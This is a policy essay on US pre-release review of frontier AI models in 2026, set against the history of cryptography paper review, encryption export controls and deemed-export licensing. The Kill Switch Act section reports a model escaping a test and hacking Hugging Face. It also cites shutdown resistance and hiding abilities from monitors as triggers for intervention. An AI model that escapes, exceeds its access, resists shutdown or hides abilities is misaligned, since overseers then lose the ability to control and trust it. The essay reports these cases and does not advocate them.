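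Free-market writers stress the lack of legal process. The day after the directive on Fable 5, the Cato Institute (2026) called it a troubling sign for the rule of law that so few facts were known. Loesel is more worried about how such powers grow. In 2022 China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it added security assessments for generative AI services open to the public. According to Loesel, regulators then turned the registry into a licensing system by withholding approval until a model fitted the state's political values. An American government that controlled releases could likewise begin by asking for safeguards against hacking and later ask why a model disagreed with federal policy.

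Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* presents the companies more as partners than as victims. Because the order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with trusted partners, the White House and a few developers could keep the best models within a chosen group indefinitely. A leading developer that is confident of its influence may prefer this to a statute. The law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the agencies "proactively" to be well placed for selection as trusted partners. Just Security took this advice as a sign of patronage.

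The obvious precedent for this position is cryptography, where the government also relied on export licences and the NSA's judgement. Ball instead draws a comparison with cryptocurrency, recalling that after the Biden administration's enforcement campaign, even libertarians in that industry came to prefer clear regulation to unpredictable force. But the cryptography controls match the events of June more closely. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* objected that Commerce had used a narrow export power to keep Americans from using an American model at home. A critic who reasons from cryptography would predict that AI controls will burden American companies while foreign suppliers catch up, and that the government will eventually abandon the controls.

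Ball would regulate the developer instead of the model. A federal agency would license private auditors, who would check whether a developer follows its own published safety plan and how it uses AI to build better AI. He argues that developers release many models, that falling costs soon make any threshold based on computing power obsolete, and that future models may change from day to day. An audit of the company would also cover models it uses internally and never releases. Ball concedes that auditors would at first only hold developers to rules the developers had written, but says that nobody else yet knows how to write better ones and that auditors working inside the companies would learn how. National-security agencies could still test models but would not be the regulator.

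### A power to block, with limits

Anthropic wanted the government to have the power to stop a model's release. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the case in *Policy on the AI Exponential* on June 10, two days before the government stopped a release. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they may carry passengers. He wanted independent experts to test models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic had previously asked only for transparency laws. Amodei explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law would probably have missed them.

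Anthropic (2026) set out the details the same day in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a company would test its own models, publish the results and regularly use an outside evaluator with no financial interest in the company. A government agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

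The framework offers lawmakers several ways to restrain that agency. They could allow it to act only on specified violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding by the developer or outside evaluator of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own opinion that a model is dangerous. They could also require it to seek every remedy from a court, with temporary orders for emergencies, and to treat equally capable models alike. With all these limits in place, Commerce could not have suspended Fable 5 simply because outside researchers had reported a way around its safeguards.

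Anthropic judged that the June directive fell short of these principles. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that holding every developer to the standard officials had applied to Fable 5 would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in getting its products back, but it had published its proposal before it lost them.

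Distrust of the president leads Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress to a similar conclusion. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But Conner argues that secret rules could let officials make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee. Officials could also hold back one company's model while clearing that of a rival in which the president's family had invested. Conner would give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

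The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Iris Liu, makes a more limited proposal. Liu would keep the voluntary scheme but divide the NSA's role, because the agency's director both helps set the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the models. These centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for government use. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does.

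The Brennan Center, a civil-liberties group, asks what happens if government testers and a developer still disagree after 30 days, which the order does not specify. The group also doubts that the agencies can do the work, since the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third. It notes that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test models and perhaps license them.

Two bills introduced in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026 would create powers of this kind. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, licensed private verifiers would assess developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, in audits like those Ball proposed. The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend a model, or restrict its development or internal use, on finding an "imminent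 catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The emergency power has two stages:

| | Provisional order | Final order |
|---|---|---|
| What the Secretary needs | A preliminary judgement that the danger is imminent | Written findings, with the factual basis |
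| How long it lasts | Up to 45 days | 90 days, renewable on new findings |
| The developer's remedy | A hearing, with a decision within 30 days of applying | A lawsuit in the federal district court in Washington |
| Who learns of it | Congress, within three days | Congress, within three days, and the public, with redactions |

The bill provides far more procedure than Anthropic got in June, when it received a letter without details. But courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one followed. A 19-day suspension like Fable 5's could begin and end without a judge considering it or the Secretary having to publish the order that began it. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced.

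The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require large developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Lieu's office gives two reasons for the bill in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026): Commerce had to use an export law "awkwardly" against Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face. According to The Next Web, officials could step in if, for example, a model resists shutdown, hides an ability from its monitors, kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. A developer that defied an order could pay up to $20 million a day.

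Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes the kill-switch power as applying to deployed models, so the bill would not create a review before release. It would also do little about open-weight models.

People who want a limited power to block mostly cite aviation and cloud security as examples to follow. Of the older regimes, deemed-export controls come closest to what they want in one respect, because Commerce publishes its rules and a university can usually work out its duties in advance. But Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review, while the right to appeal is central to Anthropic's and Conner's proposals.

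### The review is too weak

The remaining group objects that the June order requires too little. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the order's disclaimer ruled out an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a medicine before it is sold, though the idea was then popular in Washington. Yet the same section of the order directed officials to build much of what a compulsory system would need, including a test and a threshold.

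On one view, the government designed its review around the most recent emergency, because the order's threshold is based only on hacking ability. Anthropic and OpenAI both list biological weapons and loss of human control among the gravest risks, and Amodei expects that biological dangers "may soon follow" those in cybersecurity.

Critics in this group also object to the exemption for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw such a model once it is released. OpenAI supports the exemption. Lehane warned that frontier safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name" and argued that most open models are well short of the frontier and compete on cost and control. But he also expects open models to approach today's frontier and become widely available. If he is right, the exemption would eventually cover models as capable as those that alarmed officials in 2026.

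A voluntary review can also miss the developers that most need it, because a reckless company may not submit its model. Legisletter's *S. 2938* describes a 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, that would make review mandatory. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and developers that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day. The choice of department suggests that nuclear weapons were the precedent, since the department oversees the laboratories that design them.

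Some want the government to control what companies build as well as what they release. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* suggested that a government willing to block models that can hack could also forbid companies to fully automate AI development. The same newsletter mentioned reports that, days after the June order, officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, which would make it harder for outsiders to judge the quality of the tests.

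Others favour a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised a public call for a ban that would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported it. Supporters of a ban may still accept smaller measures. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI praised the kill switch bill as "a great step in the right direction", in a statement released by the Office of Rep. Lieu, but said that the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI needed more work. For someone who fears that a model might escape its developer's control, a review just before public release comes too late, because the company may have been running the model internally for weeks.

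Biology offers the best precedent for advocates of compulsory testing. The biosecurity board saw the H5N1 papers after scientists had already made the viruses, and funding agencies later began to screen projects before experiments started. Advocates want the government to act earlier with AI too, but they would not limit the duty to government-funded work, because that would exclude most frontier models.

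### What the four sides dispute

The positions differ on whether review finds danger and contains it. If supporters of agreements are right, past reviewers should have caught dangers that authors had missed, and defenders should have made good use of the delay that review gave them. If Ball is right, officials without a clear standard should have raised many false alarms. Critics who consider the order too weak expect the worst failures to have come from work that nobody had to submit.

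Supporters of pre-release review expect that a request a developer may refuse will do little harm to open research. Opponents expect people to give up more research than officials ask them to. A lawyer quoted anonymously in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* thought that cooperation was at risk, since a company that believes the government's tests are inaccurate has less reason to take part. Anthropic and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would use high thresholds to protect small laboratories. Those who want a ban intend to deter some research.

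Loesel and Conner fear that politicians could capture the review. Just Security fears capture by an alliance of politicians and large companies, and warns that making the review compulsory would entrench that alliance. If private auditors do the review, a developer may choose whichever one asks least of it, a risk Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping." Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier could lose its licence for passing a model with inadequate protections, but it would be immune from most lawsuits over a resulting catastrophe.

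**Whether review by request is lawful and voluntary.** The White House relies on the order's disclaimer, and developers can still legally refuse. The Brennan Center points out that developers had already seen the Defense Department label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, after it refused to drop limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A review that companies can refuse without fear cannot stop a reckless developer, but if they are afraid to refuse, officials have a power to block releases that Congress never voted on.

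## Cryptography: review of papers and export licences

The NSA asked researchers to submit their cryptography papers for voluntary review, and nearly all the papers it saw were published. Export licences were compulsory for companies and kept strong encryption out of much ordinary software until 2000.

### The warning letter of 1977

Until the 1970s, advanced cryptography in the United States was almost entirely confined to the NSA and the military. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate in secret without first agreeing on a secret key, the number that locks and unlocks their messages. Previously, somebody had to get the same key to both people first. Armies and embassies could arrange that, but a shop could not do it for every customer.

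The NSA regarded the technique as classified, although it acknowledged that the inventors had not used classified material. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) tells the story in Stanford's magazine, drawing on interviews and a declassified NSA history. In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Hellman's papers, received a letter from J. A. Meyer, a member. He warned that articles on cryptography came under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the rules for exporting weapons, and that the society and its authors might be prosecuted.

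Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters from *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Inman, who became the agency's director that month, denied that it had tried to suppress research. He cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative (Wallerstein 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*), though the people who received the letter had no way of knowing that.

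Hellman and two students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present work at an IEEE symposium that October. Stanford's lawyer concluded that they could lawfully publish, but he could not rule out a prosecution under the arms-export law. Hellman recalls him adding that Stanford would defend them in court but could not pay their fines or go to jail for them. The lawyer also advised against letting the students speak, because they were not Stanford employees and the university might struggle to justify paying their legal bills. On October 10, Merkle and Pohlig stood on stage while Hellman presented their papers, and the government took no action.

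Hellman had earlier asked the NSA which topics he should avoid, and its staff would not tell him. AI developers have a similar problem under the June 2026 order, because the test for whether the order covers their model is classified.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The government had a stronger power over inventors who applied for patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the head of a defence agency can ask the Commissioner of Patents to keep an invention secret if they think publishing it would harm national security. A secrecy order lasts a year, and the government can extend it. The government need not own the invention or have paid for it.

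In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied, through a foundation, for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida not to disclose the device's principles to anyone but federal agents, and told him he could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he did. According to Wallerstein, the office did not explain the order, specify how long it would last or mention any way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle got a similar order on a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. Both cases drew protests and press coverage, and the government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' order in October.

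According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987), Inman told a House subcommittee in 1980 that the NSA had sponsored 260 secrecy orders over the years and had rescinded 62 of them in a single year. But the orders applied only to people who sought patents, and Hellman had sent his work to a journal.

### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman asked a panel of NSA officials what to do about public cryptography. They gave him three options: do nothing, ask Congress for new controls, or persuade companies and academics to cooperate. He tried legislation first, but the NSA's own history describes his draft as "dead on arrival" because Congress and the Carter administration both wanted to loosen the Pentagon's control over trade and research.

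Inman had also gone to California to find out why academics cared about ciphers. In his experience, the only buyers of ciphers apart from governments were drug dealers. The researchers told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers and that the government would not provide the means. After the visit, he looked for a compromise.

In 1980, at the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They first considered requiring authors to submit every paper on cryptography to the NSA. They rejected this partly because they could not judge how much secrecy the country needed, since none of them had sought a security clearance for the work. They also thought researchers would be more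 likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

*Communications of the ACM* printed the group's proposal in July 1981 as *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group*, listed under its editor's name (Denning 1981). Under the scheme, as Wallerstein describes it, the NSA would consult the technical societies and then announce which areas of research it wanted to see. An author in one of those areas would send the manuscript to the agency and to a journal at the same time. The agency would promptly return it, marked with any changes, cuts or delay it wanted, and explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the agency nor the committee could block publication, and authors and journals could refuse at every stage.

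Davida, whose own invention had been kept secret for two months, was the only member of the group to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one. It did not, but his fear was reasonable. By April 1982 Inman had become deputy director of the CIA and had twice told scientists that the government might impose restraint if they did not practise it voluntarily, according to The MacNeil-Lehrer Report (1982), a television news programme.

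### What the reviewers saw and changed

Authors had sent the NSA about 46 papers by the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982. The NSA thought two of them affected national security, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. By 1984 the total was about 200. The NSA had challenged nine of these by its own count, and authors changed six and withdrew three. These figures don't show whether the NSA was right to challenge those nine.

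The NSA was not satisfied. It worried most that a "blockbuster" paper, one with a radical breakthrough, might slip through and do serious damage. It also had good reason to dislike reviewing papers at the same time as the journals did. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for example, routinely sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other researchers for comment, so the author's colleagues already had a paper by the time an official found a dangerous passage in it. Hellman pointed out that researchers would also give talks on their work long before they submitted it to a journal.

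The National Security Agency (NSA) could also object to cryptography research before it was funded. In 1977 the National Science Foundation, which funds much American basic research, agreed to let the NSA comment on proposals in the field, but it would not accept an objection without reasons. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of RSA, the public-key system that came to protect most internet traffic. The NSA suggested that the two researchers talk to it about funding the work itself. Adleman feared that his research would be classified.

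The foundation funded both men, but Adleman's grant required him to show the foundation any results that might need to be classified, and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT, where Rivest worked, negotiated different wording for his grant. Federal funding therefore came with a binding delay that the Study Group had refused to impose on authors in general.

The NSA could miss a breakthrough even when it reviewed the proposal. It had approved an earlier grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. According to the agency's internal history, the proposal was too general for anyone to notice the threat. After *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, the inventors received 7,000 requests for their technical report.

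Accounts differ on when the review of manuscripts ended. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it ran for a decade and then "fell apart" because uses for cryptography had multiplied. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) described the procedure as still in effect. Both can be true, since the agency could have kept inviting papers after most authors stopped sending them.

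The scheme suited the field as it was in 1981. Wallerstein counted a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA also knew more about the subject than any other possible reviewer. As banks, software companies and foreign universities took up cryptography, the agency's invitation reached a shrinking share of researchers.

Inman later changed his mind about the aim as well. Foreign governments had adopted the new ciphers more slowly than he expected, so the damage to American eavesdropping was smaller than he had feared. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he could choose again, he would ask how soon the academics' systems could protect American companies' secrets. He cited the theft of F-35 fighter jet designs as an example of the harm weak civilian security can cause.

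### Encryption as a munition

The government controlled products much more successfully than papers. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) argue that export rules reduced the use of cryptography inside the United States as well as abroad. They were not neutral, since Diffie had co-invented public-key cryptography and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with an interest in selling abroad. But they use ordinary business reasoning to explain how a rule about foreign sales could affect domestic buyers.

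The United States had two export lists. The Commerce Department controlled dual-use goods such as trucks and copying machines, and usually set rules by type of product and country. The State Department controlled munitions, and its list included encryption. A munitions exporter needed a separate licence for each sale, naming the product and the customer, and approval could take weeks or months. A software company that sold through shops often did not know who its final customers were, so it could not complete the application.

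The lists also differed on foreign availability, meaning whether the buyer could get the same thing from a foreign supplier. Congress had encouraged Commerce to consider this since 1969. The munitions law had no such provision, so the State Department could refuse a sale even if the customer would then buy from someone else. The NSA advised both departments on encryption.

The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. It could build a version with strong encryption for Americans and a weak one for foreigners, but it would have to maintain two products that could communicate with each other, and foreign customers would learn that theirs was worse. Most companies found it cheaper to sell everyone the weak version, so even an American hospital with no overseas business could end up with software designed to satisfy an export rule.

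### The 40-bit limit

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products that used either of two approved ciphers could get quick export approval if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A bit is a 0 or a 1, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys:

- 40 bits give 2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776 keys, or about 1.1 trillion.
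- 56 bits give 2⁵⁶ = 72,057,594,037,927,936 keys, or about 72 quadrillion.
- Dividing the larger number by the smaller gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536.

If a cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try keys until one works, which on average means trying half of them. Diffie and Landau estimated that a personal computer of 1992 could break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about a month. With a 56-bit key, the same computer would have needed nearly 5,500 years. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher the government had recommended to American businesses since 1977, used 56-bit keys.

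Computers soon got faster, and researchers publicly searched for the keys to encrypted messages to show how little protection the export limit on key length allowed. In 1995, Damien Doligez in France broke a message encrypted with the export version of Netscape's web browser. RSA Data Security then offered cash prizes for breaking messages with keys of various lengths. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built a machine to search for keys.

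| Date | Key length | Who found the key | Equipment and cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Damien Doligez | About 120 workstations and a few larger computers; Netscape valued the computing at about $10,000 | 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student | About 250 idle university workstations | 3.5 hours |
| June 1997 | 56 bits | DESCHALL, a volunteer project | Thousands of volunteers' computers | 96 days |
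| July 1998 | 56 bits | EFF | One purpose-built machine, for less than $250,000 | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 bits | EFF and the volunteer network distributed.net | The EFF machine and nearly 100,000 computers | 22 hours |

The EFF machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it could have tried every 40-bit key in about 12 seconds. A 40-bit cipher therefore kept out a curious colleague, but not a student with access to a university's computers or a criminal group with a quarter of a million dollars.

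The 40-bit limit still frustrated the NSA, because large-scale eavesdropping depends on sorting messages quickly. Interception equipment must select messages to record within a fraction of a second. When only a few people encrypt, their messages stand out and can all be stored, but once even a few percent of the world's traffic is encrypted, however weakly, the equipment can't pick out the interesting messages and the storage fills up. Diffie and Landau concluded that the limit was unlikely to have pleased either side.

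### Clipper and key escrow

The government also tried to give the public strong encryption that officials could unlock. In 1992 the telephone company AT&T announced a device that would encrypt calls with DES, and officials worried that such devices would defeat court-approved wiretaps. On April 16, 1993, the White House proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip. It called the chip "a voluntary program", according to USACM (1994), the policy committee of a computing society.

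Clipper used a secret NSA cipher with 80-bit keys, which allowed about a trillion times as many keys as the export limit did. But the government would still be able to decrypt calls, under an arrangement called key escrow. Each chip had its own built-in key, and two federal agencies would each receive half of it when the factory made the chip. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves.

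Almost everyone who sent written comments opposed the plan. The government adopted the standard anyway in February 1994, and AT&T put the Clipper chip in its telephone device. Federal agencies could use the chip, and it was optional for private buyers. Few private buyers chose it, and Diffie and Landau record that most people considered it a failure. Customers abroad had especially little reason to buy a telephone whose keys the US government held.

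Officials then used export licences to promote key escrow after failing to win support for it. Draft rules in 1995 offered faster approval to products with escrowed keys of up to 64 bits. In late 1996 the government announced that for two years companies could export DES products fairly freely if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. No law required American companies to build such systems, but those that wanted foreign customers had a strong reason to agree.

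### The investigation of PGP's author

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program, and released it free of charge in 1991. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for over a year whether somebody had illegally exported a munition, and the government dropped the case in January 1996 without explanation.

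Diffie and Landau suspect that a book was the reason. MIT Press had printed PGP's entire source code in a typeface that scanners could easily read, so a buyer in Paris could scan the pages and have a working program. The government did not try to stop the book. It maintained that it could control source code in electronic form, but it never argued that printed code lacked First Amendment protection. It therefore treated the same program as a munition in electronic form but not in print, a distinction that several authors challenged in court.

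PGP was also hard to license because of how its users distributed it. Export control works best when a known company makes a finished product and is accountable for it. Free software has many authors in many countries, and anyone can add encryption to a program that was exported from the United States without it.

### How the licences ended

The government gave up the controls in stages, under pressure from industry, Congress and its own advisers. Congress had asked the National Research Council to study cryptography policy, and the council assembled 16 experts, 13 of whom received security clearances. Many had served in government, and critics of the controls expected them to side with the administration. The panel concluded in 1996 that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm, and recommended letting companies export DES products easily. Most of its members had been able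 to see classified evidence, so its conclusion counts against an argument officials often make for secret reviews, that critics would agree if they knew the facts.

The administration did not follow the advice at once. At the end of 1996 it moved most encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use list. It moved the State Department's licensing staff too, and gave the Justice Department a role in decisions, so exporters expected little to change. In September 1998 it eased export controls on 56-bit products, two months after the EFF had broken a 56-bit key in 56 hours. By then customers wanted 128-bit keys, which needed no more computing power to use.

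In 1999 a bill to loosen controls on encryption exports passed all five House committees that had jurisdiction over it. Before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced on September 16 that the administration would change the rules itself. Diffie and Landau point out that this kept control with the executive branch, which could later amend its own regulations without asking Congress.

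The new rules took effect on January 14, 2000, and key length stopped being the main test. A company could export a "retail" product of any strength after a one-time technical review. If the government did not respond within 30 days, the company could ship the product, though officials could ask for more information or more time. Sales to foreign governments, and sales of equipment that protects large communications networks, remained under tighter control. Developers of open-source encryption only had to tell the Commerce Department where they had posted the code.

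In June 2000 the European Union decided to drop controls on exports among its members and close trading partners. The United States responded in July by ending the licence requirement for exports to the same countries. An American company still had to submit its product for review, but it no longer had to wait for the result before shipping to those countries.

Diffie and Landau credit the change mainly to open-source software and to the internet, where shops could not operate without encryption. Another reason was that the armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, which would not be secure enough for them while export rules discouraged companies from building in strong encryption.

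Makers of network equipment and certain other sensitive products must still ask the Commerce Department to classify them and wait 30 days before exporting under the general exception. Other companies can classify their own products, and some must file yearly reports. In 2021 Commerce stopped requiring notices about open-source code that uses standard cryptography, but kept the requirement for code that uses unusual, unpublished methods.

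The controls on products lasted much longer than the attempt to control knowledge. Diffie and Landau judge that export rules held back the spread of cryptography for forty of the fifty years the rules were in force, and the most important ideas were in print for over twenty of those forty. The rules also weakened software that protected Americans.

### The discoveries of 2026

In 2026, AI models gave the NSA a new reason to worry about public research in cryptography. At first, AI companies published their findings. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview, neither of which threatened any system in use. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents that was designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a reduced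 version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES.

VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei wrote that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and finish it.

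On December 2, the NSA and two other federal bodies disclosed in a joint notice that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) adds that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices. They are compatible if the danger is grave but some time away, which would also explain why the NSA urged a fast switch to newer ciphers.

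The next day *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic, some weeks earlier, to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The agency reportedly wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but could not establish whether all the companies had complied.

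The NSA's denial of December 8, which Barrett reported, may conflict less with these accounts than it seems to. VandeHei attributed the request to the Trump administration, not specifically to the NSA, so another office might have made it. The NSA also might not consider a request to move research into a small team to be a pause.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) gave their own account in a joint statement on December 5, announcing that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the new federal standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. The companies had reported the findings promptly and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the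 exact dates of discovery.

The statement does not mention a request to pause, but it defends the research on the grounds that early discovery gives defenders time and that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from finding the same flaws. This defence may have been a reply to the NSA, or only to members of the public who wondered why anyone was looking for them.

The current case most resembles 1981 in that the government had to ask for cooperation. The NSA had no legal power to review independent research then, and nobody has identified a law that would let the government order a pause now. In both periods, the people who made the discoveries agreed to some restraint. The reported plan for a small team to work with the agency also resembles the NSA's offer to fund Adleman and Rivest, which would have brought their research under its supervision.

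The NSA's reported request in 2026 that companies stop looking went further than the Study Group's 1981 scheme, under which the agency commented on finished manuscripts. The scheme had published steps, reasons for each objection and an appeal committee on which the agency's appointees were a minority. No comparable procedure is publicly known for the AI companies, and outsiders cannot establish whether the request was made.

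The government's attitude to strong encryption has also changed. In the early 1980s the NSA worried, among other things, that foreign governments would adopt ciphers it could not read, and export rules later kept such ciphers out of ordinary products. In December 2026 the government was urging everyone to adopt stronger ciphers. Keeping the methods secret now has a practical, temporary purpose, which is to give banks, hospitals and agencies time to replace vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing their own in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

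Companies may also find it easier to keep such a secret than academics did. Hellman's students needed publications to start their careers, while an AI company can withhold a result and still sell its products. But companies also have more to lose by refusing. A professor who ignored the NSA in 1981 risked an argument and perhaps a grant, whereas Anthropic had already lost the use of two models for part of June because of a letter from the Commerce Department.

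## Deemed exports: licences for sharing knowledge with foreign nationals

The Commerce Department's deemed-export rule is the nearest precedent for the June 2026 directive against Anthropic. It applies to knowledge shared with foreign nationals inside the United States, whereas the export controls on encryption applied mainly to products that crossed a border.

### What the rule covers

In the deemed-export rule, "technology" means information, such as a design drawing or a recipe for etching chips, that someone needs to develop, make, use or repair an item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also applies the rule to source code, which programmers write, but not to object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. A foreign engineer in Texas can therefore run a controlled program without a deemed-export licence, but may need one to read its source code.

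A site visit or a conversation can count as a release, but only if it reveals controlled technology. A visitor who walks past a closed machine probably learns nothing controlled, but an engineer who opens the machine and explains its parts to the visitor may be making an export.

The rule does not apply to US citizens or permanent residents. It also exempts refugees and others with protected status under immigration law, according to the University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule*. If two Chinese citizens do the same job in the same laboratory and one has a green card, only the other may need a licence.

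BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains that if a person has ties to several foreign countries, BIS generally goes by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. An engineer who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The State Department's rules for weapons technology are stricter and count every citizenship a person has ever held, according to *Key Definitions*, Boston College's guide for its researchers. Under those rules, the same engineer is also Iranian. Commerce applies its test abroad too. If a German firm shows controlled American technology to an Indian employee in Munich, that can count as a re-export to India.

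An employer needs a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign national only if sending the same technology to that person's home country would require one, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* (2023).

To check the second condition, the employer finds the technology on the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a five-character code. In 3A090, the code for certain advanced chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. An E in place of the A would mean technology. Each entry lists the reasons for control, such as national security or the spread of missiles, and a separate chart shows which countries need a licence for each reason. An employer may therefore need a licence to share a technology with a Chinese engineer but not with a Canadian one.

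### From application to decision

Suppose a California company wants an Indian engineer on a work visa to help design gallium nitride chips for radar. The company first works out which code applies to its technology. It can ask BIS for an official classification, but in fiscal year 2023 BIS took an average of 201 days to give one, more than five times as long as it took to decide on a licence, so companies have a good reason to classify their technology themselves.

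If the code and the engineer's nationality together require a licence, the company applies for one, describing the engineer's background, the technology and the precautions it will take. *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024), an audit by the same inspector general, lists the licensing officer's next steps. The officer makes sure the application is complete, confirms the names and addresses, and checks the code against the description of the item. The officer then considers whether the stated use is plausible and whether the recipient, here the engineer, is allowed to receive the technology. BIS's enforcement staff may add a recommendation, and a senior officer must countersign any approval.

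The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can also review the application, and have 30 days to make a recommendation once BIS refers it to them. If the departments disagree, the case goes to a joint Operating Committee and, if necessary, to a more senior committee of assistant secretaries. In fiscal 2023, the Operating Committee reviewed 614 cases and the senior committee 45, out of nearly 38,000 applications.

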